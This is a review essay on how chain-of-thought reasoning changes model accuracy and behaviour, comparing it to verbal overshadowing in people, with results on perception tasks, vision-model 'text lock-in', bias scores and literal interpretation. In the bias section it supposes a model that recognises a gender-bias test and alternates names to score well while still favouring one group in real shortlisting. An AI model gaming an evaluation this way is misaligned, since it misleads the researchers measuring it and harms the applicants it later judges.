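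With the original plates, adding an instruction to the prompt removed the deficit. When the prompt only told GPT-4o to focus on the licence plate, the model completed the list with chain-of-thought in 11 of 30 trials. When the prompt also told it to check first whether it had seen the same plate before, it got everything right on the second pass in all 15 trials, as it did when it answered directly. Ku and colleagues distinguish a model's underlying ability from its performance under a particular prompt. GPT-4o could reason its way to the right answers here, but didn't do so by default.

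### Logic, cups and apartments

On the other three tasks, chain-of-thought did not do consistent harm.

The logic task comes from a 2012 experiment by Khemlani and Johnson-Laird. The statements "If it rains, then it is always the case that the path gets wet" and "It rains, but it is not the case that the path gets wet" can't both be true. People became worse at noticing such conflicts after trying to explain how both statements could hold. Liu and colleagues gave models 3,216 problems of this kind, half of which contained a conflict. Some prompts asked only for reasoning, while others asked the model to explain why the second statement could be true. The two kinds of prompt produced such similar results that the researchers averaged them.

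The cup task comes from Schwartz and Black (1999). People saw a glass of water and an empty glass of a different size, and had to say how full the empty one should be for water to start pouring from both at the same angle. They did better when they imagined tilting the glasses than when they reasoned about it. The models saw 100 drawings and chose from four marked levels.

In the apartment task, Dijksterhuis (2004) showed people 48 statements about four apartments, each statement for four seconds. People who were then distracted chose better than people who deliberated. The models got 80 statements about each apartment, and the prompt also included how much the tenant liked or disliked each quality. There were 300 sets of apartments, at three levels of difficulty.

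| Model | Logic (one of three datasets) | Cups | Apartments (easiest level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.2% → 93.9% | 38% → 40% | 80% → 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2% → 67.5% | 42% → 38% | 81% → 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 62.7% → 58.8% | 42% → 38% | 72% → 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.2% → 68.2% | 35% → 36% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6% → 81.6% | – | 43% → 20% |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | – | 39% → 31% | – |

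Liu and colleagues attribute each mismatch to a difference between people and models. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird had chosen people without training in logic, whereas models have learned from a lot of text about it. A feel for how water moves in a tilted glass helps with the cup task, but models probably lack it, so reasoning had nothing to disrupt. People had to choose an apartment from memory, while a model could reread all the statements.

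The explanation for the apartment task is convincing, partly because the task had changed so much. A model given ratings of how much the tenant likes each quality only has to add them up, and writing out the steps helps with addition. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse, but mainly because it often gave no answer after its reasoning.

The logic results are harder to interpret. GPT-4o and Llama scored close to chance when they answered directly, so chain-of-thought could hardly lower their scores. It did lower the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which Liu and colleagues describe as the best models at answering directly, and they suggest that this may mirror the human effect. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than Opus without chain-of-thought and still gained a little from it.

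The cup task used only 100 drawings, so it could easily miss a real loss of 10 points. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that reasoning does no harm.

Explaining the mismatches one by one has a more general problem. If a loss counts as evidence of a shared limit, and a gain counts as a difference between people and models, any result fits the theory. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the tasks may have removed the harm. They mention that one could hide some of the apartment statements from a model to imitate forgetting. If chain-of-thought then hurt the model's performance, that would support their explanation much better than the gains do.

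### The comparison with earlier results

Chain-of-thought clearly hurt performance on three of the six tasks. To check whether randomly chosen tasks would show similar losses, Liu and colleagues took 378 earlier comparisons of chain-of-thought with direct answering from a survey by Sprague and colleagues. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 and compared them with their own 50 comparisons, which covered all six tasks. None of the samples had as large an average loss, and only 11 had as many losses.

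This shows that the six tasks are unusually bad for chain-of-thought compared with the tasks in the survey. But the survey included a lot of mathematics and symbolic reasoning, where chain-of-thought helps most, so a task could stand out even if chain-of-thought did little harm on it. By the paper's figures, accuracy fell in 30 of the 50 comparisons. In the 47 that don't involve vehicles, it fell by an average of only about 0.3 percentage points. Including the vehicle comparisons would probably add another point or two to the average loss.

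Some of the 50 comparisons are also questionable. One is the mismatched pair of o1-preview and GPT-4o, and three are the apartment scores of Llama 3.1 70B, which suffered from missing answers. Without these four and the vehicle comparisons, the average is a gain of nearly 3 points. The comparisons also aren't independent, since they come from only six tasks. A task that suits chain-of-thought badly will probably produce losses in several models.

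A fairer comparison would leave out mathematics and use tasks that resemble these six but on which verbal thinking doesn't hurt people. If chain-of-thought hurt models just as much on those tasks, the human results would not have helped identify where it hurts models.

### Artificial languages and later models

Liu and colleagues tested only models from 2024, and later ones may behave differently. A brief search found no rerun of their six tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. On the 100 brainteasers in *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), GPT-4o scored 39.7 percent and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 70.7 percent without extended reasoning.

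The closest evidence comes from experiments with made-up languages. Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, compared GPT-4o with o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. In one experiment, the models read short passages containing nine invented nouns. Some nouns formed their plural with "-ka" and the others had irregular plurals. The models then had to supply plurals for six new nouns.

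| Plurals in the passages | Adults using "-ka" | o3-mini using "-ka" | GPT-4o using "-ka" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 regular nouns, 4 irregular | 65% | 76% | 42% |
| 3 regular nouns, 6 irregular | 52% | 57% | 5% |

Here the reasoning model behaved much more like adults, who used "-ka" about as often as they had seen it. It also often described "-ka" as the regular ending, which GPT-4o never did.

In a second experiment, the models saw 24 sentences built from two kinds of phrase, then judged 96 new sentences. GPT-4o made slightly fewer errors than people, but o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence. When Ma and Xu asked o3-mini how it had decided, its answer in many runs was that it had compared each sentence with the examples and rejected any that did not match exactly. People improved during the test, but neither model did. In a third experiment, which used a grammar like Reber's, Ma and Xu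 found that both models resembled people.

So reasoning doesn't always make a model worse at picking up patterns from examples. But these experiments are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because GPT-4o and o3-mini differ in other ways too. The experiments also measure resemblance to people's answers rather than accuracy, since a new noun has no correct plural.

Reasoning that weakens a model's reliance on learned associations could sometimes help. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the idea that implicit bias tests measure which words a model has learned to associate, much as grammar tasks measure which letters go together. Reasoning reduced this bias in some cases but not all, and the researchers found important limits to the comparison with grammar learning.

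### Switching reasoning on and off

Many newer models have a "thinking" mode that users can switch on or off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it. Several studies from 2026 have done this on tasks that are easy to put into words.

Larni and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B whether each of 800 strings was a palindrome, a string that reads the same forwards and backwards. With no worked examples in the prompt, thinking raised its accuracy from 91.9 to 95.5 percent. With one example, thinking lowered it from 89.9 to 81.9 percent, and with four examples, from 95.2 to 88.6 percent. The losses came mostly from palindromes that the model failed to recognise.

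These losses are larger than the median loss on artificial grammars, although the rule takes one short sentence to state. Gemma4-31B, however, did about equally well in both modes on palindromes and three other easy tasks. Larni and colleagues warn that switching to reasoning also changes the prompt format and output length, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the loss. A shortage of words also can't explain why examples turned a gain into a loss.

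Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested what models can infer about people's beliefs and feelings. One set of questions, HiToM, uses stories in which some characters deceive others. The questions involve up to four levels of belief, and a two-level example is "Where does Anne think Bob thinks the ball is?" Another set, ToMATO, uses conversations, and a third, ToMBench, covers a wider range of mental states.

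| Questions | Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% → 48.1% | 58.6% → 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% → 64.8% | 73.2% → 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% → 72.9% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

Thinking helped in three of the six comparisons and hurt in the other three. Gong and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to follow long reasoning, and concluded that thinking for too long causes mistakes. On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 percent at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3 percent at its highest.

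But the models may have reached their output limit before answering. Gong and colleagues limited most outputs to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. On HiToM, the errors of DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, cluster at that length, so many of them could be responses that stopped before an answer. When the researchers cut off Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it scored 70.6 percent, much better than in either ordinary mode. If missing answers explain much of the loss, the loss has nothing in common with verbal overshadowing. A short chain-of-thought also helped on the same questions. Qwen3-32B improved from 52.5 to 64.7 percent with thinking switched off and a prompt to reason step by step.

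Models can also reach a right answer and then abandon it. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) split models' written reasoning at the line breaks and made the models answer after each part. They tested this on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Qwen3 | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Full reasoning | 55.8% | 58.3% |
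| Stopping at the first right answer | 77.9% | 91.7% |

Qwen3 had a right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one on 22 percent of the GPQA questions and 33 percent of the AIME problems. It still did far better with reasoning than without it. Reasoning can therefore hurt on particular questions while helping greatly overall, and this harm occurs even in mathematics, where written steps are most useful.

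The score in the bottom row can't be achieved in practice, because stopping at the first right answer requires knowing which answer is right. It may also include some lucky guesses, since a model that keeps changing its answer to a multiple-choice question will sometimes land on the right option. But luck can't explain all of it, because in tests with pictures, Caldarella and colleagues found more abandoned right answers when the model had no options to choose from. When they stopped the reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for two or five steps, accuracy fell slightly.

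Tang found that thinking helped stronger models slightly. It raised GPT-5.4's score on the brainteasers from 70.7 to 74.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3 to 80.3 percent. One brainteaser asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres away to have a boat fixed. The answer is to sail, because the boat has to be there. Thinking lowered scores in some categories. For example, GPT-5.4's score on everyday physics questions fell by 26.7 points. But each of the 20 categories has only five questions, and the published scores suggest 15 answers per category, which would make this drop a difference of four answers.

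Extra reasoning can therefore hurt models even on tasks that are easy to put into words, often for reasons that psychology wouldn't suggest, such as miscounted letters or a limit on output. Liu and colleagues did use the human experiments to find some large drops in performance, and the models' failure on the vehicle task closely resembles the human one. On letter strings and faces, models resemble people mostly in their scores. Developers have more reason to test a model with and without reasoning on their own task than to rely on how verbal thinking affects people.

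None of the newer studies compares material that people find hard to describe with similar material that is easy to describe, as Schooler and Engstler-Schooler did with the robber's face and his spoken statement. Testing one current model on such pairs, with thinking on and off and enough room to finish, would show whether reasoning does extra harm when the material is hard to put into words.

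## Why a vision model can follow its own words instead of the image

In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) found that vision-language models both describe images wrongly and stop using an image once they have described it. Zhang used simpler pictures than the face task and tested 15 open models, which anyone can download and inspect, and six closed ones, available only through their companies' services. Zhang compares the result to verbal overshadowing.

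The main finding is text lock-in, in which a model's answer follows a sentence it has written even if the image contradicts it. The image stays in the model's input throughout, so the model could in principle still use it.

### Two shapes and a twin

One picture shows a hexagon and another shape that overlap, and the model has to say whether the hexagon is in front. The front shape's outline continues unbroken where the two meet, while the other shape's outline stops there. Each picture has a twin in which the other shape is in front, so the two pictures have opposite answers.

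For direct answering, Zhang started the model's reply with "Answer: (" and took whichever option letter the model rated as more probable. For chain-of-thought, the model wrote up to 512 tokens after "Let's think step by step" before answering. Answering directly, Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer when the picture changed. With chain-of-thought, it wrote that the hexagon was on top in both pictures and answered yes both times.

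On 2,850 questions about position and depth in drawings and photographs, chain-of-thought reasoning lowered the accuracy of six of eight open models by 1.4 to 9.2 percentage points. It raised the accuracy of the seventh and made no clear difference to the eighth.

Zhang checked whether the length or format of the reasoning could explain this. One control replaced the reasoning with neutral sentences about the history of paper, matched for number of tokens. When these sentences came directly before the answer, accuracy fell by up to 9.3 points, because they made some models favour one option letter. When they were in a separate message, accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of direct answering. Putting the model's real reasoning in a separate message hardly helped, and showing the image again after the reasoning raised accuracy by at most 0.8 points. The harm therefore seems to come from the content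 of the reasoning.

### Writing changes which cues count

In a photograph of a street, nearer objects tend to appear lower in the frame. Four of the seven open models that Zhang studied most closely relied heavily on this cue when they answered directly. They called the lower shape the nearer one 85 to 96 percent of the time, even in drawings where height was unrelated to depth.

Writing weakened this habit in all 13 open models in which Zhang measured it. This helped with drawings where neither height nor size predicted which shape was in front, and the four models gained 0.6 to 4.8 points. But writing can also make a model neglect a useful cue. In another set of drawings, the front shape was nearly always the larger one, so a model could do well by size alone, but chain-of-thought lowered accuracy by 8 to 26 points in five of the seven models.

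This second set accounts for part of the losses on the 2,850 questions. Without it, only three of the eight models did clearly worse with chain-of-thought. On a separate collection of 767 questions about photographs, chain-of-thought made no clear overall difference for any of the seven models, because gains on some kinds of question offset losses on others.

Zhang examined 3,014 cases in which a model was right when it answered directly but wrong with chain-of-thought. In 57 percent of them, the last relation the model wrote before its conclusion was false. Most of these false statements agreed with the question. For example, a model asked whether the hexagon is in front wrote that it is. Chain-of-thought corrected a wrong answer in another 2,502 cases, and three-quarters of those contained a true relation.

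Zhang also recorded which answer each model favoured after every sentence of its reasoning. In the drawings where size revealed the answer, the sentence that switched a model from the right answer to a wrong one contradicted the image 88 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for similar sentences from reasoning that ended in the right answer. Two of the closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, judged whether each sentence contradicted the image. Zhang, the only human checker, agreed with them on 23 of 24 sentences.

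The models' internal activity carried information about the true relation even while they wrote a false one. Zhang trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to tell which shape was really in front. In three models, it was right 88 to 93 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probe couldn't have relied on what the model was writing, because Zhang compared only cases in which the model wrote the same claim.

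### Swapping the image under a finished text

A model that reasons coherently should usually agree with its own reasoning, so agreement alone doesn't show that it has stopped using the image. Zhang therefore kept the text fixed and changed the picture. Zhang gave the model the reasoning it had written for the original picture, without the final sentence, which stated the answer. Zhang then showed the model either the original picture or its twin and asked for an answer.

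The measure is

image effect = *P*(answer A, given the original) − *P*(answer A, given the twin),

where A is the right answer for the original. An effect of 100 points means that the answer always follows the image, and 0 means that changing the image makes no difference.

| Model | Image effect, direct answering | Image effect, own reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.5 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.3 | 8.4 |
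| InternVL3-8B | 26.8 | 5.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 26.8 | 4.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The first two rows are the most informative. The models in the last two rows hardly used the overlap even when they answered directly, so their use of it could not fall much.

A test with 151 photographs avoids this problem. Zhang asked the models which of two things was on the left, and mirrored the photograph to reverse the right answer. All seven models used the image when they answered directly, with an average effect of 69.6 points. When Zhang held their own reasoning fixed, the average fell to 3.4 points. The models had written 125 false relations about these photographs, and corrected none of them using the image.

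Some of the lock-in may come from conclusions left in the reasoning text. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B had an image effect of 92.8 points when it answered directly and 0.1 with its reasoning fixed. When Zhang also removed mid-sentence conclusions, the effect rose to 24.2, which is still a large loss but shows that the model wasn't ignoring the image completely.

Changing the text had much more influence than changing the image. When Zhang replaced the first claim in the reasoning with a true one and let each model continue, five of six scored 14 to 35 points higher than when they answered directly. So writing about a picture can help a lot if the first claim is right.

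### Getting from a true sentence to a wrong answer

The exception was Molmo-7B-D, which scored 12 points lower with a true first claim than when it answered directly. Its errors came at the last step. After the claim "F is in front of K", it was nearly always right when the question repeated those words, but only 17 percent of the time when the question was the equivalent "Is K behind F?"

This kind of mistake accounts for 24 percent of the 3,014 losses. Overall, the seven models stated a true relation but then drew the wrong conclusion on 29.5 percent of questions that reversed the relation, compared with 2.4 percent of questions that restated it. In the remaining fifth or so of losses, the models stated no explicit relation.

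Zhang uses these figures to work out when chain-of-thought will help. Suppose a model writes a true relation in a share *W* of its answers. It then agrees with the relation in a share *a*<sub>T</sub> of cases if the relation is true and *a*<sub>F</sub> if it is false. Each question has two options, so a model that disagrees with a false relation gets the answer right. Its accuracy is therefore

*a*<sub>T</sub>*W* + (1 − *a*<sub>F</sub>)(1 − *W*).

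| Model and drawings | Direct answer right | Written relation true | Answer agrees with a true / false relation | Right with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, front shape larger | 82% | 62% | 100% / 98% | 62% |
| Molmo-7B-D, balanced cues | 88% | 93% | 79% / 71% | 75% |
| InternVL3-8B, balanced cues | 64% | 77% | 82% / 66% | 68% |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost accuracy because it wrote false sentences and followed them. Molmo-7B-D's sentences were more accurate than its direct answers, but it drew the wrong conclusions from them. InternVL3-8B gained accuracy because its sentences were accurate enough to make up for some wrong conclusions. The formula shows which step needs fixing but doesn't explain why a model writes a false sentence.

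### How close this comes to verbal overshadowing

Some psychologists think a witness's visual memory survives her description, but that she relies on the description instead. The probe result looks similar, because the model's internal activity still contained the true depth order while the model wrote a false one. But a probe may be able to extract information that the model cannot use. When Zhang pushed the model's internal activity in the direction the probe identified, overall accuracy did not improve.

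Unlike the witness, the model still has the picture in its input when it answers. A witness who could look at the robber while she studied the lineup would presumably ignore what she had written about his nose. Visual cues have weakened overshadowing in people, but showing the model the picture again barely helped.

Text lock-in is closer to recoding interference, the explanation for overshadowing in which a description competes with the memory. True claims in the text helped the models, false ones hurt, and unrelated text did little harm. But the unrelated text was about paper, so it doesn't test whether describing one picture makes a model worse at judging another. People did get worse at recognising a stranger after describing a parent's face. The change in which cues count is closer to the other explanation, a processing shift, because writing altered how the models used the picture.

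Another difference is that the models had the words they needed. Schooler expects harm when people lack the words for what they know, but "The hexagon is in front" fully answers the question. The models went wrong because they wrote it about pictures in which it was false.

### Whether the model forgets the image

A rival explanation is visual forgetting, in which a model relies less on the image as its reasoning gets longer. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, studied models trained to reason about pictures. They stopped the reasoning at various points and made the models answer. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell. On two tests that depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than 2 points below its peak.

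Tian and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the mistakes of one model, Vision-R1. GPT-5 attributed 55 percent to misreading the image and 33 percent to faulty logic. Vision-R1 had often answered correctly at some earlier point when it misread an image. However, the researchers counted a mistake as recoverable if any of several earlier answers was right, so some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

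In one plotted example, the share of the model's attention on the image fell almost to zero as the reasoning continued. Inserting the image again at four points raised it sharply. Across the tests, models that were shown the image again were about 1.5 points more accurate than models that reasoned normally.

Zhang agrees that models hardly use the image after writing their reasoning. Blocking access to the image changed 27 to 54 percent of direct answers but only 2 to 9 percent of answers given after reasoning. The disagreement is about the cause. If length alone made models neglect the image, the sentences about paper should have done so too. Lock-in may also reduce attention to the image, since a model that takes its answer from a sentence has less need for the picture.

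We can't use the small gain from showing the image again to choose between the explanations, because the two studies showed it at different points. Zhang showed it after the model had finished reasoning, when any false sentence was already written, while Tian and colleagues showed it during the reasoning, when it could still prevent one.

The two studies may also differ in how long the models reasoned. The seven models Zhang studied most closely averaged between about 50 and 220 tokens. The example that Tian and colleagues plot runs to about 250, but it may not be typical. Many of Tian and colleagues' tasks were multi-step math problems, while Zhang's questions usually depended on one relation. Forgetting could matter more in long solutions, where a model needs the image again after many lines of algebra, and lock-in could matter more in short ones. Researchers could test this by swapping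 the image at several points in a long solution and comparing the results with those for filler of the same length.

### Models that can draw what they can't describe

A model may also be able to draw something that it can't describe accurately. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them. The drawings failed about 6 percent of the requirements on a checklist, while the descriptions failed 45 percent. For example, the description of the poster for the second Harry Potter film had Harry holding a wand instead of a sword.

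The 45 percent is probably too high. Aerni and colleagues found invented characters and objects in the model's first outputs and added them to the checklist as things that should not appear. These came from the descriptions, so the descriptions were bound to fail most of those items. But the descriptions also got about five times as many ordinary details wrong.

The researchers then trained two smaller open models to draw 600 invented people from their names. The drawings usually had the right eyes, hair and accessories, but the models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the same people. They had learned to draw the faces with the same part of the network that produces their text, but their training never included describing the people from their names.

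These experiments suggest that one of Schooler's premises also applies to models: they can hold visual knowledge that they can't put into words. They don't show that describing does harm, because no model described a poster before drawing it. A test would be to have ChatGPT-5 write its faulty description first and then draw the poster. If the drawing repeated the description's mistake of giving Harry a wand, the result would be much closer to verbal overshadowing.

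### The models that checked again

Chain-of-thought didn't clearly hurt any of the six closed models in Zhang's study. On the ordinary twins, five got nearly everything right with or without it. Zhang then made the pictures harder, with thin overlaps, low contrast, blur and extra shapes. Accuracy on these ranged from about 60 to 97 percent, and chain-of-thought still did not significantly reduce any model's discriminability. But most of these models had already reasoned in hidden text before answering "directly", so the study partly compared more reasoning with less.

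Fixing each model's own reasoning and swapping the image divided them into two groups.

| Model | Image effect, direct answering | Image effect, own reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62.0 | 1.3 |
| HY4 | 18.0 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14.0 | 2.7 |

The first three models rechecked the image and followed it when it contradicted their text. The other three locked in, following their text instead of the image, on easier pictures too. But chain-of-thought didn't clearly hurt them either, because the relations they wrote were about as accurate as their direct answers. Lock-in therefore hurts accuracy only when a model writes something less accurate than the answer it would have given directly.

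Rechecking doesn't guarantee a right answer. Claude Opus 5.5 had written a false relation about 17 of the original pictures. Each relation was true of the picture's twin, but when the twin replaced the original, Claude often switched to the opposite answer. Zhang takes this to mean that Claude noticed that the image had changed but did not correct its original mistake. Claude may also have misread both pictures in the same way.

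It isn't clear why the two groups differ. The three models that locked in had their hidden reasoning switched off for the final answer, while Claude and GPT-6 Astra usually reasoned before giving it, and there is no record of whether Gemini did. GPT-6 Astra answered 59 pairs of easier pictures and five pairs of hard ones without hidden reasoning. It followed the image in all 59 easier pairs but gave the same answer to both twins in the five hard pairs. Switching hidden reasoning on and off in the same model, with the same fixed text, would show whether it causes the model to recheck the image. If it does, writing more may undo the effect of a false sentence, as long as the model checks the image again first.

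Other researchers propose giving words a smaller role. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) found that many answers from six vision-language models copied the text when it disagreed with the image. They argue that models should use language to communicate but not as their internal medium, and accept that this would make them harder to audit. In *Skip the Talk, Re-Focus on Vision*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) replaced written reasoning with four learned non-word tokens in a task where a model must outline the object a question refers to. Their system scored 70.4 on the main measure of overlap with the correct outline, compared with 65.5 for a system that reasons in text.

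Guo and colleagues justify this with a result from information theory. If *Z* is the model's internal state, *T* is text produced from it and *M* is the correct outline, then

*I*(*M*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *Z*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Text can't reveal more about the outline than the state it came from. But this makes words a bottleneck only if the rest of the system has nothing else to go on. A vision-language model still has the image, so the theorem doesn't explain why it stops using it. The new system also had extra training in where objects are, which could account for some of the improvement.

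The strongest evidence that using words doesn't inherently cause lock-in comes from retraining a model that had it. Zhang trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 5,040 examples made from new drawings. Each example combined an image with reasoning the model had written earlier, and the correct answer always depended on the image. In one version of the training, the reasoning contradicted the correct answer in only 13 percent of the examples. After this training, with the model's old reasoning about photographs held fixed, the effect of mirroring the photograph rose from 1.3 to 90.7 points. The loss from chain-of-thought on the 2,850 questions shrank from 3.0 points to 0.1.

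This trial tested only one model, and the questions about the mirrored photographs were the same kind as those in training. When Zhang replaced the photographs with plain grey images, the model's answers still agreed with the written relation 96 percent of the time, so it hadn't simply learned to ignore its own text.

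## Whether asking a model to explain its behaviour changes that behaviour

People often ask a model why it did something. An accountant may ask why it flagged one invoice and not another, and safety researchers ask models about choices that look dangerous. The usual worry is that the explanation will be wrong, but asking for it might also change what the model does, which psychologists would call reactivity. These problems need separate tests because knowing whether an explanation is accurate doesn't tell us whether asking for it changed the model's behaviour.

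Suppose a user asks a model to choose between £500 for certain and a 50 percent chance of £1,200. Whether an explanation can change the choice depends on when the model writes it.

| When the model explains | Effect on the choice itself | Effect on other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | The explanation can change it | Can affect later choices in the same conversation |
| After choosing, in the same conversation | The explanation can't change it, but knowing about the request in advance might | Can affect later choices in the same conversation |
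| In a separate conversation | None | None |
| In text that developers later use for training | None, if the choice came first | Can affect choices in any future conversation |

The third row holds because a conversation doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. If the user opens a new conversation and asks why someone might prefer the gamble, the model will be as likely as before to take the gamble when it gets the original question. Individual answers may differ, but only by chance. The third row would be wrong if a chat service saved notes from one conversation and inserted them into the next, as some do, or if a company trained a later model on its users' conversations, as it may.

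People, by contrast, carry memories from one occasion to the next. Weeks later, the women who had explained their taste in posters were still less satisfied than those who had not.

### Explaining before answering

Researchers call the two possible orders explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain, where the "prediction" is the model's answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) includes an example of the first order, in which Qwen2.5-72B had to pick the nonsensical statement from a pair about doors. The model wrote, "A closed door cannot be walked through as it blocks the entrance." It then chose the statement that a closed door can be walked through, with a probability of 100 percent. Any other answer would have contradicted its explanation.

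The model might well have picked the same statement without explaining. Better evidence comes from studies that switch a model's reasoning on and off.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Molly Apsel and Michael Jones gave models a shuffled list of words, half about careers and half about family, and had them assign a name such as "Ben" or "Julia" to each word. The bias score is the share of career words given to Ben plus the share of family words given to Julia, minus 1. A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1, and one that ignores it scores about 0. They tested 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and ran each test 50 times per model and condition.

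| Models | Bias score without reasoning | Bias score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| All | 0.49 | 0.30 |

The overall reduction was 39 percent, and the paper's headline figure of up to 91 percent applies only to some settings. The models followed the stereotype for about 74 percent of words without reasoning and 65 percent with it. The result for Claude is the most convincing, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The first row compares two different models, so something other than reasoning could explain the drop. Reasoning made no clear difference to Gemini or Llama.

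Apsel and Jones had expected reasoning to weaken learned associations in general, as it seems to do with artificial grammars, so they ran a second experiment with words such as "restore" and "cause". Neither word is positive or negative in itself, but people usually restore good things and cause bad ones. The models tended to match "restore" with pleasant words and "cause" with unpleasant ones, and reasoning did not reduce this tendency in any model.

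So reasoning doesn't seem to make models ignore associations. Apsel and Jones suggest that it lets some models apply the values they learned in training, which cover racial and gender stereotypes but not the word "restore". This seems to me a likely explanation of both experiments, but Apsel and Jones didn't check it by analysing the models' reasoning. A model that writes "this looks like a test for gender bias" and then alternates the names would get a low bias score on this test but might still favour Ben when shortlisting real applicants.

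### Reading "some" more literally

In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a choice between two acceptable answers, so a change in a model's choice is neither an improvement nor a decline, as a change in a bias score would be. If someone says "Some boys play", a listener usually takes her to mean that not all of them do, although the sentence is also logically true if every boy plays. Kou and colleagues asked models whether they would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all boys play".

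Qwen3-8B answered yes to 38.8 percent of such questions with thinking off and 1.1 percent with it on. Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models tested read "some", "or" or both more literally. Four models became less literal, five showed no significant change, and one changed only on yes-or-no questions. GPT-5 gave the everyday reading of "some" 21 percentage points less often at high reasoning effort than at minimal.

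This could matter to a programmer who tells a model that some of the tests failed. With thinking on, the model is more likely to allow that all of them might have failed. But thinking didn't make models more literal about everything. Qwen3-8B became 17.5 points more accurate on one test at interpreting indirect answers, and 10.7 points more accurate with figurative language.

The amount of writing can reverse the effect. Kou and colleagues cut off Qwen3-8B's thinking at various points and made it answer. It gave the everyday reading 36 percent of the time with no thinking text, 52 percent after 128 tokens and 1 percent when it had finished thinking. A researcher might therefore conclude that explaining makes this model less literal if they asked for two sentences, but more literal if they asked for a full page. The larger Qwen3-32B did not show this early rise.

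The effect also depends on the format of the question. Thinking made Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose the everyday reading of "some" 21 points more often when it had to answer yes or no, but 5 points less often when it had three options. Tests of how explaining affects a particular model should probably use more than one format.

### Writing down a problem and ignoring it

In other cases, a model's behaviour hardly changes even when its reasoning contains a good argument for changing it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention rate. One source, an analyst, described a sensible method and sometimes added statistics that couldn't be right. For example, the analyst reported 75 percent retention across 2,400 accounts, with a 95 percent interval from 74.97 to 75.03. With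 that many accounts, the interval should run from about 73.3 to 76.7.

To measure the analyst's influence, Pradhan and Goley calculated

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources).

If the others average 46 percent, the analyst says 75 and the model estimates 65, the analyst's influence is 19/29, or 0.66. It would be 0 if the model's estimate matched the others' average and 1 if it matched the analyst's figure.

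When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, impossible statistics influenced the models about as much as valid ones. Pradhan and Goley tested Qwen3-32B and three Claude models with thinking on and off, and the influence of the two kinds of statistics differed by at most 0.03 in every case. But the models nearly always noticed the impossible interval when given only the analyst's claim and asked to review it.

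Thinking changed some of the models' behaviour. In Qwen3-32B, describing a proper method with valid statistics raised the analyst's influence by 0.24 with thinking on and by 0.11 with thinking off. But thinking didn't help any of the four models tell good statistics from bad ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval 29 percent of the time when reasoning about customer retention, and in about half of those cases it endorsed the analyst anyway. In one, it called the interval "suspicious" and then decided to give the analyst's figure significant weight.

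More specific instructions had a larger effect. When Pradhan and Goley gave the models a checklist of statistical errors to look for, the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.67 to 0.28. The influence of valid statistics also fell, from 0.68 to 0.50, so Pradhan and Goley describe the result as blanket scepticism. That seems a little harsh, since the gap between the two grew from 0.01 to 0.22. With Qwen3-32B, however, the checklist made both kinds of statistics more influential.

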